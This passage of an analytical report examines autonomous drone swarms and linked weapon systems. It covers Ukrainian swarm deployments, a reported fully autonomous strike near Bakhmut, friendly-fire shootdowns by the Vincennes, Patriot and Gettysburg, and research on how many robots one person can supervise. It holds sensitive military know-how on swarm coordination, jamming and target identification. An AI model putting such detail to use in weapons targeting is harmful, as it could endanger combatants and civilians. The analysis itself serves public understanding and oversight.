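Much of the public information about combat use comes from The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025), which Cherevko (2025) summarises in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the swarm software more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Other units had flown up to eight at once, and tests had reached 25. The first missions laid mines, and later ones attacked soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. A crew of three does work that would otherwise take nine people.

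*Drone Swarms Go to War*, another digest of the same reporting, describes how the operator and the drones divide the work. The operator sets a zone, and a reconnaissance drone searches it and sends back video. When the operator marks a target in the video and orders a strike, two bombers, each with up to 25 small bombs, coordinate when each will attack by comparing distance to the target, remaining battery power and available munitions. Similar quantities are used to set bids in an auction. The bombers continue until their software recognises that the target has been destroyed, though the operator can abort.

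The two summaries differ on the most important point, which is when the operator orders an attack. Cherevko's could be taken to mean that the operator gives the order in advance and the drones then find and attack a target alone. In *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the operator orders each strike after seeing the target on video. Swarmer's developers support the second version, writing in Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, that the operator confirms the target and makes the final decision. Developers have an interest in saying so, but United24 Media's *Ukraine Showcases Advanced Drone Swarm Technology* reports the same arrangement from trials involving seven Ukrainian manufacturers, with one operator choosing the target and authorising the attack. On this evidence, the typical Ukrainian group is a swarm, since its members exchange information and adjust to one another, but it is not an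 autonomous weapon.

That conclusion holds for the first attack on a target. It is less clear for later ones, because the software determines whether the target is destroyed and therefore whether to drop more bombs. The operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, a restriction meant to reduce exposure to enemy interference. The operator may therefore have to wait up to a minute to send an order to abort, and up to two if jamming blocks the first attempt. A quadcopter flying at 50 kilometres per hour covers more than 800 metres in one minute. If soldiers in a trench raise their hands after the first bombs fall, the operator may see it on video and still be unable to stop the second bomber in time.

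The drones communicate with each other over short distances, which makes their links harder to jam. Cherevko also says that at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. Swarmer was preparing to test 100 drones and designed its software for up to 690. Three drones form three pairs, while 690 would form more than 237,000, so the usual three-drone missions provide little evidence of how the network would perform with a large group.

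Swarmer's mission counts call for similar caution. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's interviews, put the total at more than 10,000. By September 2026 Fink and Westlake counted more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, many under jamming. The company's software "supported" these missions, which could mean that it helped a single drone navigate or that it coordinated an attack. The total is evidence that Ukrainian forces use the product heavily, but it is not a count of swarms and does not include a failure rate.

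Independent and official judgements are more cautious. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research organisation, judged in a report on Russian and Ukrainian drones that the battlefield AI revolution had not yet arrived. It noted that swarm drones rely on software to communicate, target, divide tasks, recognise images and avoid collisions, so a weakness in any of these functions can spoil the mission. In March 2026 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, said that several companies were developing swarms of interceptor drones, which shoot down other drones. The version closest to practical use, according to prm.ua, was one operator controlling several drones, which is still some way from a large group that organises itself.

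Fink and Westlake warn, though it counts against their own product, that once drones have entered contested airspace and lost contact, there may be little chance to correct bad intelligence, and autonomy can accelerate the consequences. They use this to argue for better-verified intelligence, which Swarmer's partner Molfar Intelligence provides. The warning still holds, because three drones that coordinate perfectly on the wrong trench will do more damage than one.

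### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* made public a test from about two years earlier. According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, a Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar launched ten quadcopters towards a section of the front. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* adds that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which the onboard software searched for targets and attacked whatever it found.

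People chose the area and the moment of launch but made no decisions after that. Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that there was "no connection to the drone at all", not even a video feed. Remotely piloted drones later inspected the area and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

Until there is evidence that the ten drones coordinated, the strike is best described as ten autonomous weapons launched together, not as a swarm. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls them a "small swarm", and Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) describes "a swarm of ten machines", but neither reports any messages between the drones. Kokhanovskyy's phrase "no connection" does not quite rule out coordination, because it may refer only to the link with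 people on the ground, which drones can lose while still communicating with each other. They could also use their cameras to respond to one another. But his account mentions no shared detections, claims on targets or reactions of one drone to another.

If the drones did not communicate, nothing prevented several of them from attacking the same truck. The result would be some evidence that this happened, since ten drones produced only three known hits. The others may have hit the same trucks, missed, or run out of battery without finding anything. The strike may show that people launched a group of machines with no means of recalling them, but it is not proof that machines have coordinated a killing without human involvement.

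Even that much depends largely on Kokhanovskyy, who was not present at the test, according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*. The Ukrainian military did not answer New Scientist's questions. The timing is also uncertain. Glavnoe places the test during Ukrainian counteroffensive operations, but Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 its troops were defending Chasiv Yar. The military expert Roman Svitan describes the technology differently in Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*. He says "Terminator" is software that takes over when a drone loses contact with its operator. Such a drone starts under human control and becomes an autonomous weapon on the way, perhaps because the enemy jammed it, whereas Kokhanovskyy's drones were supposed to attack without an operator from the start.

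Kokhanovskyy's admission has some credibility because it is awkward for the government whose embassy hosted the press event. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, though officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies. But a drone maker can gain from a reputation for advanced technology. Kokhanovskyy said the unit tried the system once and nobody used it more widely.

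### What goes unpublished

The Navy's accidents show how selectively information reaches the public. In April 2025 the office buying the drone boats announced on LinkedIn a successful demonstration of their control software, "a major step forward in advancing maritime autonomy". The towing accident happened about two months later and the collision soon after, and the public learned of both from journalists. Without leaked videos and anonymous sources, the April demonstration might still be the programme's best-known result. The Air Force Research Laboratory, to its credit, disclosed the software fault in its first Golden Horde test, although under a headline that announced a success.

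Unreported failures distort any estimate of reliability. If one mission in a thousand went wrong, Swarmer's 100,000 missions would include about 100 failures, but outsiders could not tell whether there had been 100, none or 10,000. The count would also have to distinguish between harmless crashes, two drones bombing the same place, and attacks on the wrong people. Armies have a legitimate reason to keep such details secret, since an enemy could use them to learn which kind of jamming works.

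The other large gap in the evidence is communications. In its accounts of Golden Horde, the laboratory mentions no jamming of the radio links between the bombs and gives no figure for lost messages. To find out whether real weapons perform any better than Lott and Honary's simulated robots when messages are lost, a tester would have to block a measured share of the weapons' messages, repeat the flight many times and publish every run, including the bad ones. CODE came closer than Golden Horde to meeting the first condition, but with simulated targets.

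Even the unit that launched weapons like those near Bakhmut may lack the information. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone without a data link may leave no operator log or video. The piloted drones that arrived afterwards could film two bodies and a truck, but their footage could not show what each of the ten weapons had detected before it attacked, or whether any of the dead had been trying to surrender.

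## How have linked weapon systems hit the wrong aircraft?

Armed forces publish little about the failures of their newest drones, but official investigators have examined several accidents with older air defences in detail. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, and in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a fighter from its own carrier group. None of these systems was a swarm, but their crews relied on tracks and identification friend or foe (IFF) replies that several machines had already processed, and networked autonomous weapons would rely on the same kinds of data.

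### USS Vincennes: a track number that changed aircraft

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a radar to computers and missiles. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship destroyed the airliner with two missiles, killing 290 people.

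The first mistake was that an operator attributed a military IFF reply to the airliner. Military aircraft can reply in a code called Mode II, while civilian aircraft use Mode III. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the US Navy's historical command, the airliner sent only Mode III. The Mode II reply that the Vincennes also picked up most likely came from an F-14 fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The official investigation, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (Fogarty, 1988), gives a possible explanation. The operator had set the "range gate", the zone from which the system accepts replies, over the airport. The gate did not follow the airliner automatically, so the ship may have kept sending IFF queries to whatever was parked there.

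A sailor then checked the airline schedule and found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was 27 minutes late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. The crew now believed an F-14 was coming towards them.

A nearby frigate, USS Sides, also received the F-14 label, but its commander, David Carlson, doubted it. The aircraft was climbing steadily, sent out none of an F-14's typical radar signals, and did not react when the Sides pointed its missile radar at it. Carlson concluded that it was an airliner but didn't tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave its crew better information than he had.

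The two ships also shared track numbers. When two ships detect the same aircraft, each gives it a number. Their computers compare positions over the data link and, if the tracks match, merge them under a single number so that one aircraft does not appear as two. The other number becomes free for reuse. In Cox's account, this produced the following sequence:

1. The Vincennes tracked the airliner as number 4474, and the Sides tracked it as 4131.
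2. Aegis matched the two tracks and kept 4131 for the airliner.
3. The computer gave 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, which was descending towards its carrier.
4. The captain of the Vincennes, William Rogers, asked what 4474 was doing.
5. His crew answered that 4474 was descending at a speed of 450 knots.

The captain had asked about the airliner using an outdated track number, so the answer he received described the Navy jet. The airliner was climbing at about 360 knots. The radar had measured both aircraft correctly, and nobody had misread a display at this step.

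The official investigation supports part of this account. In his endorsement of the report, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. An operator then began to report that it was descending. Twenty to thirty seconds later, Rogers decided to fire. The recorded data contradicted the operator's reports, and Crowe conceded that investigators could not satisfactorily reconcile the two.

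A swapped number would explain the reported descent and is consistent with the reported speed. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public statement, that the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing at 400 to 475. The 450 knots in the crew's answer equals about 518 miles an hour. This is circumstantial support for Cox's version, but it does not settle the matter, because the operator testified to several reports of falling altitude and one mistaken answer would not account for all of them.

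Crowe doubted that the error changed the outcome. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, in the middle of a gun battle, and the aircraft had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label, the crew would have kept their original label, "unidentified assumed hostile", and acted the same way. Crowe was not a neutral judge, since he had given the public the wrong information. If he was right, a correct track number alone would not have saved the airliner. A crew that assumes an unidentified aircraft is hostile will count every missing reply against it, including replies that an innocent pilot had no reason to send. The ship's own radar data, which showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, could have given Rogers a reason not to order the crew to fire.

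### Patriot: a rare error with millions of chances

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked on such systems for more than 35 years, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it, so it works as an autonomous weapon.

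On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery fired in self-defence and killed both of the Tornado's crew. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, reports that American investigators thought the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was probably not working. A British inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement and Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, and found that the battery lacked the communications equipment to receive a wider picture of the airspace. Shukla argues that the Patriot crew could have paused, because nobody expected such missiles in that area, and that a pause might have given the system time to correct itself.

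After this accident, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was meant to give people a chance to check the target again. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

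The director did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in, and so triggered a launch without having decided to attack anything. An Army board thought the director could still have stopped the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and may not have known they were shooting at an aircraft.

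The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls behind these accidents and a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery:

- **Identification:** The IFF mode then in use, Mode IV, performed very poorly. Training exercises had revealed the problem many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- **Shared awareness:** Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not reliably exchange tracks or match one system's tracks with another's. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak connection to its own headquarters.
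- **Largely automatic operation:** The Army had trained operators to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, almost everything in the sky was friendly.

About 60 Patriot fire units, each a radar with its launchers, took part in the campaign. They engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could cause an accident.

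Suppose each of 60 fire units observes each of 41,000 flights once, for a total of 2.46 million observations. If the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, the expected number of mistakes is 2.46, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,460,000, or about 91%. At one mistake per ten million observations, the chance would still be about 22%.

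With the same figures, if the system also detects all nine real missiles, it produces about 11.5 alarms, of which 2.46 are false. More than one alarm in five would be triggered by a friendly aircraft, even though the system judges friendly aircraft correctly 99.9999% of the time. If there were 900 missiles and the same number of flights, fewer than one alarm in 300 would be false. A crew could therefore reasonably trust the software in the war its designers had in mind, but would be wrong to trust it in Iraq.

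Hawley counts two shootdowns in 11 engagements, which is close to the calculated number, but the match is partly luck. No fire unit could observe every flight, and a unit would check an aircraft within its range many times. The errors were also not independent, because a broken transponder that fails to answer one query will fail to answer the next. A second check reduces the risk only if it uses different evidence, such as another type of radar or a message from the aircraft's controller.

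### USS Gettysburg: faults that the crew did not know about

More than twenty years later, the US Navy had a newer IFF mode, Mode 5, and much better data links. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's aircraft struck Houthi forces in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and missiles. Afterwards, in the early hours of 22 December, the Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18 fighters coming in to land on the Truman for cruise missiles and fired at them. The two people in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

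Three systems could have helped the Gettysburg recognise the jets. IFF could query them directly. Link 16, a military data link, carries tracks between ships and aircraft and lets friendly aircraft report their position and identity. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) lets ships and aircraft combine their radar measurements into common tracks, instead of sharing only finished tracks. According to Shukla, the Gettysburg deployed with known problems in all three.

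In the week before USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18, the ship's log recorded an average of eleven faults a day in Mode 5 of its identification friend or foe (IFF) system. Five more failures and resets followed in the last five hours before the shootdown. The crew did not report them to the strike group, although its commander had ordered every ship to have fully working IFF. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation on several kinds of intermittent failure, including outdated IFF data on the displays and IFF information that did not match tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC).

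Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the investigation report, describes a Link 16 outage from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. Greenwich time. That outage ended more than two hours before the Gettysburg fired at about 11:25 p.m. However, the ship had lost the link many other times in the preceding days and hours, and the investigation also listed a fault in the position and identity reports that Link 16 carries.

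Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an opinion piece from before the Navy released its findings, states that CEC was down and that the accident could not have happened if it had been working. Accounts of the investigation support only the weaker claim that CEC on the Gettysburg was deficient, and in Shukla's timeline a radar aircraft started a CEC network that evening. If IFF replies were not attaching to CEC tracks, the crew could have tracked a jet accurately without knowing it was friendly.

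Other sources of information were also limited. The radar aircraft had trouble with its radar, and the Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. A new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat information centre, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown.

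The meaning of an "unknown" contact depended on whether IFF was working. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten friendly jets approach the ship for every enemy missile, and that missiles always appear as unknown. If IFF fails to identify only 1% of friendly jets, an unknown contact has a 91% chance of being a missile. If it fails to identify half of them, the chance is 17%. The crew would see the same symbol in both cases, and could not tell which figure applied without a report of the fault. This is why the investigators' phrase "expectation and false belief" matters. The operators assumed that Link 16 and IFF were working, so they treated missing information as a sign of danger.

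The Navy put most of the blame on people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (4 December 2025), cites a lack of joint training, of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. The Gettysburg had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Its crew had a few printed slides about that night's operation, but these left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which fighters would hand targets over to ships. The Truman controlled the fighters and the Gettysburg controlled the missiles. The Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, when the first jet had only checked in with the carrier's approach controllers.

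Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", given everything he could have known. That judgement seems fair, but the official summary includes too little about the equipment. Navy officers told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting faults in Aegis.

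Senior officers on the Truman could have intervened too. The group worked by "command by negation", under which a subordinate may act unless a superior objects. The Gettysburg announced over the radio that it was engaging a track, and nobody objected. Soon afterwards someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". According to Air Force Times, the officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The second launch came about 40 seconds after the first, so only a very quick objection could have prevented it. An order to cease fire still mattered because the Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet, though it did not end up firing at it.

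### Does more connection reduce error?

One lesson people draw from these accidents is that weapons need better links. The Defense Science Board recommended better shared awareness, and the Tornado case supports this, because a battery that received the wider air picture might have recognised that the aircraft was returning home. On the Gettysburg, working identification links would probably have marked both jets as friendly. On the Vincennes, even one sentence by radio from Carlson would have given Rogers a reason to doubt the F-14 label.

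Some arguments for linking more weapon systems go beyond the evidence. On 1 March 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, apparently because of friendly fire. Within two days, Forecast International's *Downing of U.S. F-15s and the Role of Joint All-Domain Command* (2026), by a defence market analyst, used the loss to argue for investing in a Pentagon networking effort worth nearly $10 billion, while admitting that the cause was unknown. On 4 December 2026, an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). Until investigators explain these losses, they are evidence that friendly fire continues, but not that missing links caused it.

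The opposite lesson is that links spread errors and create false confidence. The track-number swap on the Vincennes could not have happened without a link. If the ship had tracked the airliner on its own, the airliner would probably have kept the number 4474, and Rogers would have been told, when he asked, that it was climbing. Being linked also discouraged Carlson from speaking, because he assumed that the more advanced ship already knew. The Gettysburg's crew had less reason to trust their network than they realised. A crew whose link fails intermittently may mistake missing data for evidence about what is in the sky, while a crew that knows it has no link has to look for information elsewhere.

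Both lessons apply to some of the errors, but what a link carries matters more than how many links there are. A second radar's measurements can expose a false track because they are new evidence, unlike a copy of the first radar's label. Drones in a swarm can become too confident for the same reason, when they count one detection twice. A link is also much safer if its users can tell when it has failed. A display could show the time of the last valid IFF reply next to each track, and software could prevent a track number from being reused while a crew is considering an attack. After the Vincennes accident, Crowe recommended that the ship's large display show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which Rogers had needed to ask.

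The Defense Science Board suggested a form of protection that needs no link, safe return corridors, which are routes along which air defences expect friendly aircraft. Corridors have limits too. Flight 655 was inside its civilian air corridor, but Crowe gave this little weight because such corridors covered more than half of the Gulf and an attacker could also use one.

### How far the cases apply to more autonomous weapons

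People were involved in each of these accidents. They approved the shots from the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, a crew could have prevented the Tornado's destruction by waiting, and in the F-18 case a person gave an order without understanding its effect. The accidents are better evidence of problems with the information that weapons and their operators receive, and these problems apply directly to autonomous weapons. A swapped track number or a missing IFF reply can mislead a drone that takes its targets from a shared network, just as it can mislead a captain.

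More automation would remove some of the errors. Software on the Vincennes could have read the airliner's altitude from the radar data, which were accurate, so nobody would have had to ask a colleague about 4474. Noise, darkness and fear would not have affected it. But if its designers had programmed it to attack any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings, it might have fired anyway, and sooner. Software on the Gettysburg would have started from the same "unknown" label as the crew. To do better than they did, it would have needed either facts from outside its own data, such as the jet's radio call to the carrier, or a rule against firing when IFF had been failing all week.

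Automation can also remove the chance to correct a mistake. Carlson judged the airliner correctly from its behaviour, despite the wrong label on the shared track. The F-18 was lost because Patriot responded to an order to prepare by launching. However, keeping a person in control of every shot also carries risks. After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force allowed the batteries to fire only with its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to work, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. The restriction did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came.

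Four shootdowns are not enough to show whether links or automation make air defence safer overall, because investigators do not write reports about the shots that a working link prevented. The Patriot arithmetic can be applied to drones with more confidence. If 100 drones each examined 1,000 objects a day and mistook a harmless object for a target once in a million times, they would make one such mistake every ten days on average. If they made the mistake once in 10,000 times, they would make ten a day, and someone would have to find those ten among 100,000 judgements before the drones attacked.

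## How many weapons can one person supervise?

The Vincennes and the Gettysburg each had a room full of people to interpret a few tracks, whereas swarm designers want one person to supervise many machines. How many that person can supervise depends on the task. With 100 drones instead of ten, ordering a search of a valley takes about the same effort, but checking every proposed target takes about ten times as much.

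### Fan-out

Engineers estimate this limit with fan-out, the number of robots one person can run effectively at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive fan-out from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and give the order.

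fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly for 90 seconds without help and each interaction takes 15 seconds, the operator can attend to six other drones during those 90 seconds. Fan-out is therefore 90/15 + 1 = 7. Each drone takes up 15 of every 105 seconds, or one seventh of the operator's time, so the operator would have no time left for an eighth drone.

Increasing neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts orders as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the operator would run fewer robots. A slower robot also has a longer neglect time, because it takes longer to run into an obstacle.

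The formula assumes that no two drones need help at the same moment. When two do, one has to wait, so a later version of the formula adds waiting time to interaction time. With an average wait of 15 seconds, fan-out in the example drops from 7 to 90/(15 + 15) + 1 = 4.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, compared four such estimates with the performance of 12 people. Each person guided two, four, six or eight simulated robots through an unfamiliar maze to collect objects, and lost any robot still inside after eight minutes. The number of objects collected rose with team size up to about six robots, but teams of six and eight lost more robots than smaller teams did. The best size was between four and six, and none of the four estimates predicted this consistently.

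One reason was that neglect time grew with the size of the team. People with few robots kept correcting them, while people with many left them alone for longer. Participants with more robots also became worse at choosing which one to help next. An operator of armed drones who attends to the wrong one may miss another that is about to attack a bus.

Researchers still use the method. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, used a version of the formula to choose fleet sizes of 5, 10 and 15 drones for its tests. In its preliminary trials, each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds, and each manual takeover took about 38 seconds.

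Fan-out treats every robot as a separate job, so it doesn't work for swarms that people steer as a group. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* distinguishes systems in which the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots from systems in which it stays constant. For example, an operator who can send the whole swarm to the next valley with one order might need 15 seconds to give it, whether the swarm has seven drones or 700.

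Something else then sets the limit, such as the space available. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), online players used a swarm of simple robots to push an object through a maze. The task had an optimal number of robots, perhaps because of the relative sizes of the robots, obstacles and object.

Human attention still matters when an operator has to watch the group. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to name one swarm size that people can manage in every situation. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour.

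When the swarm grew by eight drones from one clip to the next, accuracy fell below its usual level for that size, and when it shrank by eight, accuracy improved. After a loss of only two drones, people tended to find the work at least as hard as usual for the new size, as if the effort of watching the larger group had carried over. In combat, enemy fire and reinforcements would change a swarm's size often. Software could report a missing drone automatically, as the researchers point out, so the experiment is better evidence about attention than about a real operator's duties.

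### Four ways to steer a swarm

An operator can steer a whole swarm by choosing a preset behaviour, changing the swarm's parameters, controlling a leader or altering the environment. UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms*, a brief from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes robots that each carry a library of behaviours. The operator picks one, such as "search", "surround" or "return", and the robots work out the details. Using preset behaviours takes little training and bandwidth, but it restricts the operator to situations the designers foresaw.

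An operator can change parameters to adjust a behaviour that is already running, for example by increasing the spacing between drones or strengthening the cohesion rule that pulls neighbours together. The effect on the group can be hard to foresee because each drone's response changes the situation for the drones around it. Limits on area and time are easier to understand. UNIDIR notes that such limits may affect the swarm only indirectly, by restricting where and when it can operate.

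When a swarm has a leader, the operator flies that drone and the others follow. This is intuitive and takes about as much effort as flying a single aircraft. However, a change of course may take time to spread from neighbour to neighbour, and losing the leader cuts the operator off from the rest of the swarm.

An operator can influence a swarm through its environment, real or virtual, for example by placing a beacon on the map that attracts, repels or redirects any robot that comes near it. In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared beacons with giving orders to selected robots, using a swarm that searched for and gathered objects. An order acts on the selected robots at one moment, while a beacon keeps influencing robots that arrive later. A virtual no-attack zone around a hospital would work the same way, provided every drone had received it.

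Some systems combine these methods. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the user draws on a touchscreen to show where the robots should concentrate, and the robots spread out to match the drawing. The same drawing works for ten robots or 100, but it doesn't let the user control what any particular robot does.

### When an early order makes things worse

Fan-out assumes that a robot performs worse the longer its operator ignores it, but Sycara (2016), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that delaying an order can improve a swarm's performance, an effect known as "neglect benevolence". According to *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), the effect arises because a swarm needs time to settle after one instruction before it is ready for the next. The effect influences how accurately the swarm keeps to its direction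 and how well it stays together.

A simple calculation shows how waiting can save time. The drones in a line are 400 metres apart, and the operator has just ordered them to reduce the spacing to 100 metres. Each second, they cover about a tenth of the remaining difference. The operator then decides that 200 metres would be better.

- **New order sent at once:** The drones approach 200 metres more and more slowly, and take about 30 seconds to come within 10 metres of it.
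- **New order sent after 11 seconds:** The old order has by then brought the spacing down to 200 metres, so the drones only have to stay there.
- **New order sent after 30 seconds:** The drones have closed up too far and must spread out again, which brings the total to about 51 seconds.

The best moment to give a swarm an order depends on what the swarm is doing, which may be hard for an operator to see. In a 2015 experiment, Sasanka Nagavalli, Sycara and colleagues asked people to choose when to order a simulated swarm to change formation. People learned to give the order close to the best moment, and did better when the display showed the quantities the robots were trying to agree on.

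An anxious operator who keeps sending corrections may make a swarm less orderly. But designers need to make sure that an order to stop an attack works at any moment, even if the formation hasn't settled and the order leaves the drones scattered.

### One person and about 100 robots

The largest test of group commands with published measurements of the operator's workload came from another DARPA programme, OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). Its teams worked in mock towns where the US Army trains for urban combat. In November 2021, at Fort Campbell, one team used cheap ground robots and small drones to search buildings, locate a "high-value target" and disable enemies. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the team's two swarm commanders, who usually took turns, and concluded that one person can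 supervise such a swarm.

The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a tabletop model. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan that could launch whole groups of vehicles at the press of a virtual button. During the mission, the commander added "tactics", such as surveying a building, and the software could pick suitable vehicles nearby. In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview about the study, Adams compares these tactics to the plays that an American football quarterback chooses and adjusts.

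Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software converted the readings into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores, or about 3%, reached that level.

Overload came in bursts. On the day important visitors watched, the team tried to launch every vehicle at once, and about 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes indicated overload, compared with under 5% afterwards. The longest burst in the study lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day when the communication network kept failing.

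One commander felt "red lined" when unable to rely on the software to choose vehicles, because it mixed real drones with simulated ones. Launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety staff, so the commander had to pick vehicles one by one. Fan-out describes this situation, in which effort grows with the number of machines.

The figure of "about 100 robots" needs some qualification. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the whole shift, but the team had only 91 real ones, so at least 12 were simulated. They were not all active at once, because drones kept returning for new batteries or after an "enemy" had disabled them. On the final day the team deployed 110 vehicles, but both commanders worked at the same time, each covering part of the area.

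Other people changed batteries, watched for danger and told the commander which tactics to issue. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes another OFFSET team, divides the human work among five roles. Its swarm commander sets objectives and adjusts the plan but does not directly command the swarm.

The workload scores are also rough. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it every week, so newly trained soldiers might find it harder. Visual workload is probably a large part of the job, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated it from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Stress appears to have raised some of the other scores, because it makes the heart beat faster even when a task is easy.

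For weapons, the more important limitation is that the commanders did not have to identify real targets, for example by deciding whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, represented civilians, enemies and bombs, and a drone's camera only had to read them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software might make more errors and add to the commander's workload. The team had found live video of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited.

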